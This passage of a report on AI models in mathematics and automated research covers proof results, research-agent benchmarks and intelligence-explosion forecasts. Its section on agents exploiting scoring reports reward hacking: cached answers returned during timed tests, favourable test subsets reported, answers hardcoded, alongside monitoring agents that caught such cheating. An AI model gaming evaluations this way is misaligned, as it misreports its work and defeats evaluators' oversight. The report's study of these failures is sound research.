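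### Gowers on the mathematics that suits language models

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written a few days after OpenAI's August announcement, the Fields medalist Gowers (2026) tried to identify models' mathematical strengths. Gowers argued that if models were better than people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would already have produced many more results. Models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples, including the non-sofic group and those that disproved the unit-distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomials. Gowers suggested that models might be particularly good at this kind of search.

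This hypothesis bears on whether exact execution and discovery are separate capabilities. A counterexample can be hard to think of but quick to check, while a general proof has to cover every case. If a model's results were mostly counterexamples, that would suggest it had good ideas but could not carry out long arguments. This would be imperfect evidence, since some counterexamples need a long proof that they work.

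Gowers noted that the hypothesis still needed an explanation of why counterexamples would suit language models and, less obviously, a definition of a counterexample. The natural definition, an object that lacks a property all objects of its kind were supposed to have, also covers some results that mathematicians regard as theorems. For example, Vinogradov's theorem states that every odd number beyond some point $N$ is a sum of three primes. If it were false, every $N$ would have the property that some larger odd number is not such a sum. Vinogradov found an $N$ without that property, so his result fits the definition. Gowers explains that the real work was in showing how to treat an arbitrary large number, and $N$ was almost an afterthought. A usable definition has to identify which object a mathematician is mainly trying to find or understand, and a statement's logical form does not always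 show this.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes a claim about every algorithm for 3-SAT, so a single faster algorithm is a counterexample to it. But the model had to prove that the algorithm is fast and correct on every input. In October, OpenAI's model also found a faster method for matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers. It needed only one good method to show that two $n \times n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^{9/4}$ steps. Proving that no method can do better required an argument about every possible method, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI did this on November 24. He had not expected any bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P versus NP.

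The October figures count strongly against the idea that models can find only counterexamples. Only 78 of the 372 results rest on a counterexample. Even the August list included general theorems, among them new limits on how densely equal balls can fill space. But the figures do not show whether models are better at counterexamples than at proofs, because that depends on how many problems of each type OpenAI posed. If 400 of the 4,000 problems had a counterexample to find and the other 3,600 needed a general proof, the model would have succeeded on 20% of the first group and 8% of the second. Gowers's hypothesis would then still hold in a weaker form.

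In October, OpenAI also used a newer model, whose training had begun two weeks after Gowers wrote his post. General proofs may have become common because models improved at long arguments. Gowers had predicted that the post might be of historical interest within months. He had noted in it that models had not yet produced a large number of results, and they did so eight weeks later.

### New ideas and new combinations

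Some of the results seem to contain ideas with no close precedent. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games code "alien craziness", unlike either the long code or a later variant, the short code. She suspects a proof using a more natural code may exist, so the model may have found a route that people would not have chosen. Aaronson points out that the October matrix multiplication algorithm takes a completely different approach from the methods that held earlier records.

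Other results look more like skilful combinations of known methods. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari nevertheless called the theorem a result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A new combination of known methods can therefore prove results that experts consider out of reach.

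In the June round of First Proof, models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying familiar techniques on new problems. Howlett reports that one model solved a problem using a strategy that the problem's authors had identified but found too tedious to pursue, so the model's advantage was in carrying it out. A model that does ten times as much calculation can use ideas that a person would reject as impractical, so better execution can lead to more discoveries even if the model's ideas are no better.

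In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the mathematician David Harvey (2026) credited the October model with both abilities, praising its "brilliant ideas" and its perseverance. OpenAI's new algorithm multiplies $n$-bit whole numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which most specialists had believed impossible. Harvey wrote that most of the other results had at least been expected to be true.

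Under this report's definition, a new and valid combination counts as a discovery if nobody supplied the procedure. But the distinction still matters in the training experiments, where small models learned to combine skills much more readily than to find a new strategy. The Unique Games code suggests that not all language models have this limit. The source of that model's ability is unclear, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the model.

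Willison (2026) quotes an account of the mathematician Terence Tao's hopes for "big mathematics", in which people do the creative parts of a project and AI does most of the technical work. The October results partly reversed those roles. The model found the new code and proved that it worked, and people spent weeks making the argument understandable.

### The role of checkers, attempts and people

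The results rule out the strongest claim of separation, that language models can do either open-ended discovery or long exact arguments but not both. In most of the October cases, one agent did both from a single prompt. But the results do not show that the two depend on a single ability. Solving a problem requires both a good idea and good enough execution, so the list of solved problems would look much the same if the abilities were separate. The roughly 3,600 failures would be more informative, because they could show whether the model more often lacked a good idea or failed to carry one out. But OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the successes.

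Luck over many attempts explains little of the October record. If the model had attempted each of 4,000 problems once, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it would have solved about four. Solving 372 requires an average chance of about 9% per attempt, or less if OpenAI allowed several attempts at each problem. Each attempt may still involve a lot of trial and error, since an agent can try and abandon many approaches in several million tokens. For the August results, OpenAI described its ten problems as a selection and did not report how many failures there were.

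The importance of proof checkers varies across these results. The Olympiad models and the pilot round of First Proof show that models can write correct proofs of several pages in ordinary language. The August arguments show the same for research problems, because the model found them before Lean was used. For the October results, it is unclear how often the agents checked their work with Lean while working. The Riemann proof depended most heavily on Lean, though it is unclear from Alpöge's four-page note how much of the argument existed before the code was written.

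Other language models can act as less reliable checkers. According to Howlett, a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends to give up or invent a solution, and developers use other models to check its work and push it to continue. Such a setup may also explain why the startup Physical Superintelligence could prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing that was not on OpenAI's October list. The company ran an internal Claude model inside its own software, but Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, doesn't know how much the software contributed.

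People chose nearly all the problems. Mathematicians had already identified them as important, stated them precisely and often worked out what a solution would imply. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone on that conjecture as rumours spread of an AI proof, so some researchers were still making progress without an AI proof. Finding a good question is a separate part of research, and a model's success at answering questions posed to it is little evidence that it can find good ones. Claude's result in August on the zeros of the zeta function is a small exception, since Anthropic had asked for something else.

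### Withdrawn proofs as a measure of fidelity

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Adding the 14 repaired proofs gives 17 known failures, or about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts. If each manuscript contained 1,000 inferences, the horizon formula would imply about one error in 42,000 inferences, though this estimate of step accuracy is speculative.

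That figure would be almost meaningless as a measure of the model's fidelity because it leaves out errors that nobody had yet found. Aaronson wrote on October 7 that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues". If all 17 failures came from the 216 results without a complete Lean proof (58% of the total), the known error rate in that group would be about 8%.

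The published results make the model look more accurate than it is, because OpenAI released only the attempts that appeared to succeed. OpenAI or the model may have rejected many others first. The count also combines very different kinds of error. A gap that an author can fill in an afternoon is a lapse in execution, but a proof may also fail because its central idea doesn't work. Human mathematicians often have to repair new proofs too, so 14 repairs in 372 results is not surprising.

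A better test would have a model write complete proofs without a checker and then translate all of them into Lean, including the incorrect ones. Researchers could count the false steps per thousand and record whether each needed a local correction or a new idea. OpenAI may already have some of this information for its ten August results, because the model had to translate each argument into Lean.

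## AI agents doing research: ideas, implementation and response to results

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. An agent trying to improve a machine-learning model has to think of a change, write the code, run an experiment and decide what the result means. If the experiment fails, the cause may be a bad idea or bad code. Some researchers try to tell these apart by scoring each stage of a complete run, while others have one person or model supply the ideas and another carry them out.

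### Scores for the stages of a run

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 engineering tasks, such as training a model, speeding up software and writing code for graphics processors (GPUs). Each task began with a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve. A program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

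The researchers calculated three scores from the record of each run:

- **Solution framing** measures how high the agent's best result so far stood in the early, middle and late parts of the run. An agent scores well by finding a strong solution soon.
- **Execution** measures how often the versions that the agent saved ran and gave correct output, with a deduction for failed attempts to build the code.
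- **Feedback control** compares the final result with the best one during the run. It also measures how fully and quickly the agent recovered after a change made things worse.

Across the seven models, framing scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, execution from 0.88 to 0.97 and feedback control from 0.77 to 0.93. All the models could produce working code, and they differed more in how soon they found good solutions and how well they kept them. The agents wrote their own code and could repair it before saving it, so the execution score doesn't measure procedural fidelity, such as whether a model can keep count of a few hundred identical items.

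The framing score doesn't isolate ideas either. If two agents have the same good idea but one needs three tries to make it work, that agent's best result rises later, so its framing score is lower. In the simple model of creative work, the score reflects the whole product $q \times p^n$, not just $q$, the chance of a good idea.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final results (0.66 and 0.65) and identical framing scores. GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.96 against 0.89) and Gemini at feedback control (0.92 against 0.86). A single general ability can't explain why each model led on one of these scores, if both scores measure what they are named for. Gemini's lead in feedback control is doubtful, though, because it saved only 2.5 scored versions per run on average, compared with 10 for GPT-5.5, and so had far fewer chances to make a good result worse. When its results did get worse,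 it earned 32% of the available credit for recovering, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5.

The strongest and weakest models' scores were 0.24 apart on the average of three attempts but only 0.12 apart on the best of three. Weaker models could often reach a good solution, but not reliably. This may be because they had good ideas less often or carried them out less carefully.

### Two ways to count new solutions

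Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 classify each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. The largest group, 44%, stacked several established techniques on a standard approach. People then checked every solution that Opus had labelled a novel approach, and kept the label for only three. These came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the two models with the best results. All three solutions used familiar components in an unexpected way. The true number may be higher, because nobody checked whether Opus had put novel solutions in other categories.

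Bhushan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in machine-learning contests. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 on a novelty scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.74 for human gold medallists. Yet only 21% of GPT-5's runs performed well enough for a medal. Among the human medallists, average novelty rose with medal rank, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. Within GPT-5's runs, however, changes in how far it departed from its earlier attempts had almost no correlation (-0.02) with changes in performance.

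The two studies define novelty differently. Bhushan and colleagues compared each solution with the most similar ones that people had published for the same contest, so a well-known technique counts as new if nobody had used it there. Li and colleagues required the core idea to go clearly beyond established approaches to the task. Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions written for the wrong contest, to see how their scale treats solutions that are merely different. These averaged 2.39, so a solution can evidently score high on this scale and be useless. GPT-5's solutions scored well below that, so they were not simply irrelevant.

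The results also depend on which solutions are compared. Li and colleagues classified only the best of three attempts, which tends to exclude unusual solutions that perform badly. Bhushan and colleagues compared agents with people who had all won medals, so the people were certain to look more successful. A comparison with ordinary entrants would be fairer to the agents.

The studies also used different models and tasks. Bhushan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, which are older than the models in the other study, on contests that many people had already tackled. The results are still compatible. Agents often do something unusual, but they rarely find something both new and better, as discovery requires.

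### How agents narrow their search

Agents tend to explore different approaches early and then settle on one. Bhushan and colleagues classified Qwen3-32B's written reasoning and found that the share considering fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early in a run to 25% by the end. In one GPT-5 run on identifying diseases in cassava leaves, the agent reached the top novelty score with its fourth solution. It then kept refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

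Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar narrowing on scientific problems in *Automating ML for Science*. They gave four agents the best published models for 20 benchmarks in 11 fields, with problems such as designing RNA and finding signals of dark matter. Each agent had eight GPUs and 12 hours to improve each model. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average.

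Most of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting learning rates and enlarging models. The agents also misjudged what was new. Claude repeatedly described a standard schedule for lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Agents that found a working approach in the first hour often spent the rest of the run tuning its details.

Zhong and colleagues then wrote three short sets of instructions. In the first, they told the agent to survey the literature and adopt the persona of a "crazy research scientist" who disdains tuning. In the second, they explained how to keep the GPUs busy. The third was an hourly prompt to consider whether it was still trying anything creative. Average improvement rose to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

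The most striking case involved a model that predicts power flows in an electrical grid. Claude Opus found a way to check predictions against the laws of physics, without labelled answers, and made that check the main goal of training. The reduction in error rose from 64% to 91%.

The instructions left the models' parameters unchanged, so some of the narrowness must have been habit rather than missing ability. But the researchers tested all three sets together, so better use of the GPUs may explain as much of the gain as bolder ideas do.

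Ideas that look original individually can also lack variety as a group, which scoring each idea's novelty separately would not show. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cluster around particular types of opportunity, while ideas in human papers are more varied.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

Li and colleagues classified 252 solutions and found that 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring, more than five times as many as took a novel approach. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 exploits, which made up 22% of its 36 solutions. Choosing each model's best attempt probably raised the number of exploits, because a successful exploit tends to get a high score.

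In a separate experiment, the same researchers had agents write down lessons from one task and use them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". In its next task, speeding up a standard cryptographic function, it calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the function was no faster.

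Agents game evaluations much more often when they have the opportunity. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks using scientists' original code and data, and it gamed the evaluation on five of them. It reported results for only a favourable part of the test data, used test data to choose a model, changed the measure of success or wrote answers directly into the code. For the main experiment, the researchers repaired the data and code, hid the test data, and had one separate agent run the final test and another look for cheating. The checking agents had caught every known case from the pilot, and they found no cheating in any run of the main experiment. This result is therefore little evidence of how the same models would behave with weaker safeguards.

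An exploit resembles a discovery in that the agent had to find the method itself, but the exploit's result isn't valid. An exploit also breaks the task's rules or defeats its purpose. The agent may still execute it perfectly, so this isn't a failure of procedural fidelity in the sense of losing track of a long procedure.

### A fixed coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the coding. Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions. The test supplies the problem and measures the other two skills.

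The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. Another model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher can't see the code or run its own experiments, and a monitor checks the descriptions so that the Coder doesn't have to make research decisions. Each run can use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

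Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each of the eight tasks, to play the Researcher with the same Coder and limits. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

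Every Researcher uses the same Coder, so a consistent difference between two Researchers must come from the experiments they choose and the conclusions they draw. Some models might choose better experiments if they could see and write the code themselves, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Opus 4.8 play both roles. Its multiplier barely changed (0.80 alone and 0.84 with a separate Coder), but the uncertainty is wide enough that separating the roles could still help or hurt somewhat.

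TasteVal measures something closer to planning than to open-ended discovery. A model with access to the literature classified 540 of the AI Researchers' submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was new to the field. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this result doesn't show that models are behind people at discovery. The tasks may reward good choices among known methods, or 40 hours of GPU time may be too little for anything more radical.

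The tasks also come with a clear score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this could be due to chance, but one would expect a drop if models depend on a good verifier.

One piece of evidence for a single general ability is that a model's position on Epoch's general index closely predicted its TasteVal multiplier. But newer models do better on both, so the match may partly reflect release dates, as with the correlations between other tests.

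### Why efficiency grew faster than final scores

The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Jaffe and Sherburn, compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Both figures come from the same runs, but they differ because the first measures how soon a model reaches a given score and the second measures how high its final score is.

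Suppose, as an illustration, that the expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the GPU time doubles, reaching 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is $m$ times as efficient gets as far in 40 hours as the expert would in $40m$ hours, so

$$\text{final score} = 1 + 0.1 \log_2 m$$

Doubling the model's efficiency raises its final score from 1.0 to 1.1, and an eightfold increase raises it to only 1.3. When further improvements are hard to find, a small lead in the final score can mean a large saving of time.

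The same curve can make steady progress look like acceleration. In this example, every 0.1 rise in the final score means efficiency has doubled. If final scores double every 14.6 months, the rise from 0.2 to 0.3 takes 8.5 months, but the rise from 1.0 to 1.1 takes only 2.0 months. The real curves vary from task to task.

 

The faster doubling since December 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in ability. A laboratory short of computing power would care most about efficiency, but the final score is more relevant for judging whether models can reach results that experts can't.

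### The same ideas before and after people carried them out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025) found that researchers judged a model's ideas more novel than those of human experts. In a later study by the same group, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an expert's idea or one from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the idea came from an expert or the AI system.

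| Average score | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on each measure, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

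People executed every project, so the study did not test how well AI models execute ideas, although its title could be misread as saying that they have good ideas but execute them badly. The AI ideas turned out to be worse than they had looked on paper. Even their novelty scores fell by a point, although the researchers had not changed the core methods.

Poor execution is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and how faithfully they followed the original idea. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, all to details of the experiments. In six AI projects, they replaced a costly evaluation by people with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out didn't affect the conclusion. A more likely reason is that reviewers of the original proposals often assumed a method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could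 see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models, so the result may not hold for other fields or newer models. But ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which shows that a rating of an untested idea is a poor measure of discovery.

### One executing agent, two sources of ideas

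Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, had an AI agent do the execution instead. They built a system that develops ideas from a network of published findings, and used the part of The AI Scientist-v2, another system, that writes code and runs experiments to test those ideas. They compared the results with those The AI Scientist-v2 got from its own ideas. Both systems used GPT-5.4.

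On eight machine-learning tasks, the new ideas won 75% of comparisons with all the rival systems, and The AI Scientist-v2's own ideas won 56%. On nine biomedical tasks, the new ideas won 65% and The AI Scientist-v2's won 54%. Direct comparisons between the two are less conclusive. Based on the published scores, the new ideas won on 11 of the 17 tasks, lost on 5 and tied on 1. If the two sources were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

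On one task in the study, Yu and colleagues could not find the proposed mechanism in the executing agent's saved code, so the score for that task may reflect something the agent did on its own. Using the same agent to execute every idea is therefore not enough, and someone also has to check that it carried out each one.

### Judging proposals without carrying them out

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's Fellows Program, involves no execution. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and chooses the better one. Experienced researchers had rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were confident and differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

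Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the preferred choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 agreed on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which is a poor guide when both proposals answer it.

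TASTE isolates judgement from coding, but it judges models by what experts prefer rather than by what works. Si and colleagues' results show that experts' opinions of untested ideas can be a poor guide to how those ideas turn out, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right.

Claude Opus 5 was near chance on TASTE but slightly ahead of the best human experts on four TasteVal tasks. A plausible reason for the difference is that TasteVal provides a score after each experiment, so a model can recover from a poor first choice. The tests also differ in subject and standard, so these results don't establish that there are two kinds of research taste.

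In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search tool improves models' ideas. They had 33 models write scientific hypotheses from a supplied reading list and then by searching the literature themselves. Searching raised ratings for feasibility, clarity and specificity, especially for the strongest models, but left ratings for originality unchanged. If the ratings are sound, a search tool helps models ground their ideas without making those ideas more original.

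Language models supplied those ratings, however, and nobody tested the hypotheses. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such ratings. It paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge that read only the final text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to a search tool didn't prevent this.

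### Learning from results

Li and Chen also point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one that began the project. In one of the eight projects they traced, researchers wanted a model to describe tables in words after seeing only a few hundred examples. In their first experiments, the model easily learned to copy facts from a table but not to write fluent sentences, so they combined a copying mechanism with a language model that could already write. The final idea depended on the results of an earlier experiment, so a study that fixes the idea in advance leaves out part of the discovery process.

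Li and colleagues directly measured the value of earlier results by stopping agents about halfway through 32 tasks and continuing each run in two ways. One agent kept its history, while the other started from the same code without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. They then compared the next version each agent saved.

Six of the seven models scored higher on average with their history, with gains ranging from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.15 for LongCat-2.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.01 lower on average because a few unfinished versions scored zero, but its score rose on more tasks than it fell.

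This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a record full of errors made later errors more likely. The difference may be that a running total requires only the latest value, so old mistakes are a distraction, while a failed research experiment is useful because it rules something out. The history still did harm in some research runs, when an agent kept relying on a mistaken conclusion or refining a solution that had stopped improving.

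Models also interpret results less carefully than the best experts do. In the strongest human attempts among the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck, and it often put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time. These are known procedures that the model could easily describe, so its weakness may lie in applying them without a reminder.

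Written lessons carried over from one task to another can help agents. Among Li and colleagues' agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most from them. Its lessons emphasized checking the rules, testing each change and returning to an earlier version if necessary. Without the lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Much of that improvement came from avoiding failures rather than from better ideas.

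### Which designs separate the abilities

A score measures one ability separately from others only if the experiment varies that ability, or who supplies it, and holds everything else constant. Several of these studies do this, at least approximately.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Who chose the experiments | The coder |
| Si and colleagues | Who supplied the idea | Execution by randomly assigned experts |
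| Yu and colleagues | Which system supplied the idea | The executing agent |
| Li and colleagues, erased history | What the agent could remember | The model and its code so far |

Li and colleagues' framing, execution and feedback scores don't measure each ability separately, because one model did every stage and each stage affected the others. The scores are useful for finding where a run went wrong, but a low score for one stage may result from a weakness in another. The novelty ratings describe the finished solution, so they can't show whether the agent lacked better ideas or had them and failed to make them work.

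The designs that isolate the source of ideas all hold execution constant. None gives the same experiments to several coders of different ability. TasteVal could be extended to do this by having several models play each role, Researcher and Coder, in every combination. If one model was the better Researcher with every Coder, and another was the better Coder with every Researcher, that would be a double dissociation between choosing experiments and implementing them.

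Even that would not show whether a model follows procedures exactly, because a coder can test a program and fix it. The Coder would also need tasks in which mistakes are hard to notice, such as applying the same detailed criteria to a thousand documents without skipping any, and the Researcher would need problems that known methods can't solve.

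## What each pattern means for the risks of automated research

AI companies already use agents for part of their own research. The relation between agents' ability to follow known procedures exactly and their ability to make open-ended discoveries will therefore affect how fast AI improves, how far people can trust agents' results, and what attackers can do with the same models. The two abilities could improve together, or either could improve faster. People and programs could also compensate for the weaker ability. The pattern may differ between fields.

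### How AI research could speed itself up

Davidson and Eth (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do all the work of AI research. Each generation improves the software behind the next, which then does research faster. The loop can run without more chips, because better software gets more research out of each one. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

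Suppose that AI researchers work twice as fast each time software efficiency doubles. If doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency twice, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before but takes only 71% as long. If the first doubling took a year, an endless series of them would take about three and a half years, although physical limits would stop it at some point. If doubling the total research brings only half a doubling of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

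A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a rough guess of how much progress an explosion would bring if one happens: about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress at recent rates in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth in the same time.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats coding and research taste separately and divides the future into three stages. In the model, AI first becomes able to replace a company's whole coding staff, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, but it helps less and less once the company runs short of computing power for them. Better taste still helps then, because the company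 learns more from each experiment.

The model therefore allows for a "taste-only singularity", in which progress keeps accelerating through better taste alone, with no gains in coding and no extra chips. Let $S$ be software efficiency. If taste grows in proportion to $S^m$ and the effort needed for further progress grows in proportion to $S^\beta$, then

$$\text{growth rate of } S \propto S^{m-\beta}$$

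Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, if a doubling of efficiency makes further progress 50% harder but improves taste by 60%, the growth rate rises by about 7%.

Coding skill and research taste correspond only roughly to exact execution and open-ended discovery, because agents can fix faulty code and good taste may only mean choosing well among known methods.

### Both abilities rise together

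The feedback loop is most likely if fidelity and discovery improve together, because neither then limits the other. Forecasting would also be easier, because a general measure of ability would predict both.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the results of TasteVal, their test of how well models choose experiments, into the AI Futures Model. Since December 2025, models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch's general index. The parameters assumed by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had implied a doubling about every 8 points. Using the faster rate raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, moved the median arrival of superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and raised the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. In the model, superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work by twice the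 gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The figures are based on the assumptions that the recent trend will continue and that untested parts of taste, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve at the same rate. They also depend on results from a single GPU, with quick and clear scores, carrying over to research on thousands of chips. Models have improved on TasteVal mostly by tuning and adapting known methods, and the trend could slow if further gains require new ideas.

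The rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the 8 implied by Kokotajlo's parameters. The substitution shows that the forecast depends heavily on how fast taste improves, but the data are too limited to say that Kokotajlo's figure was wrong.

The AI Futures Project reacted cautiously to early results from the same test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster raised an estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept a higher estimate of 3. The forecasting model also now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes the fastest explosions less likely.

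Research could speed up greatly without superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman taste and full automation of coding. It still predicts that, at current rates of growth, AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

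In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strong the feedback is now. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

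Their estimate leaves out research taste, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Automating the last part of the work could therefore matter a great deal.

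Even with both abilities at a high level, a shortage of computing power could limit the pace of research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the simpler model, thinking replaces experiments easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra thinking is almost useless without extra chips. The disagreement affects a large share of research computing, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

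Jaffe and Sherburn have a little direct evidence on this point. When they kept Claude Opus 5 thinking while its experiments ran, instead of letting it wait, its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

This pattern has mixed effects on trust. Agents would botch fewer experiments, so their reports would contain fewer accidental errors. But an agent with aims its developers did not intend would also make fewer of the mistakes that might reveal those aims. An attacker could have one system invent a method and then apply it, without an expert's help at either stage. But companies could treat a rise in general ability as an early warning of both dangers.

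### Exact execution ahead of discovery

If models become much better at carrying out research than at directing it, the pace of research depends on how much of the work only people can do. This may already be happening in coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are that AI doubles coding speed at AI companies, that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to full automation, and that the gain over unaided work doubles every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 (twice the unaided speed) to 19 (20 times the unaided speed) in about 21 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

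Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how the remaining human tasks can hold research back. Suppose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of research tasks and does an unlimited amount of work on them. The most it can multiply research output by is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

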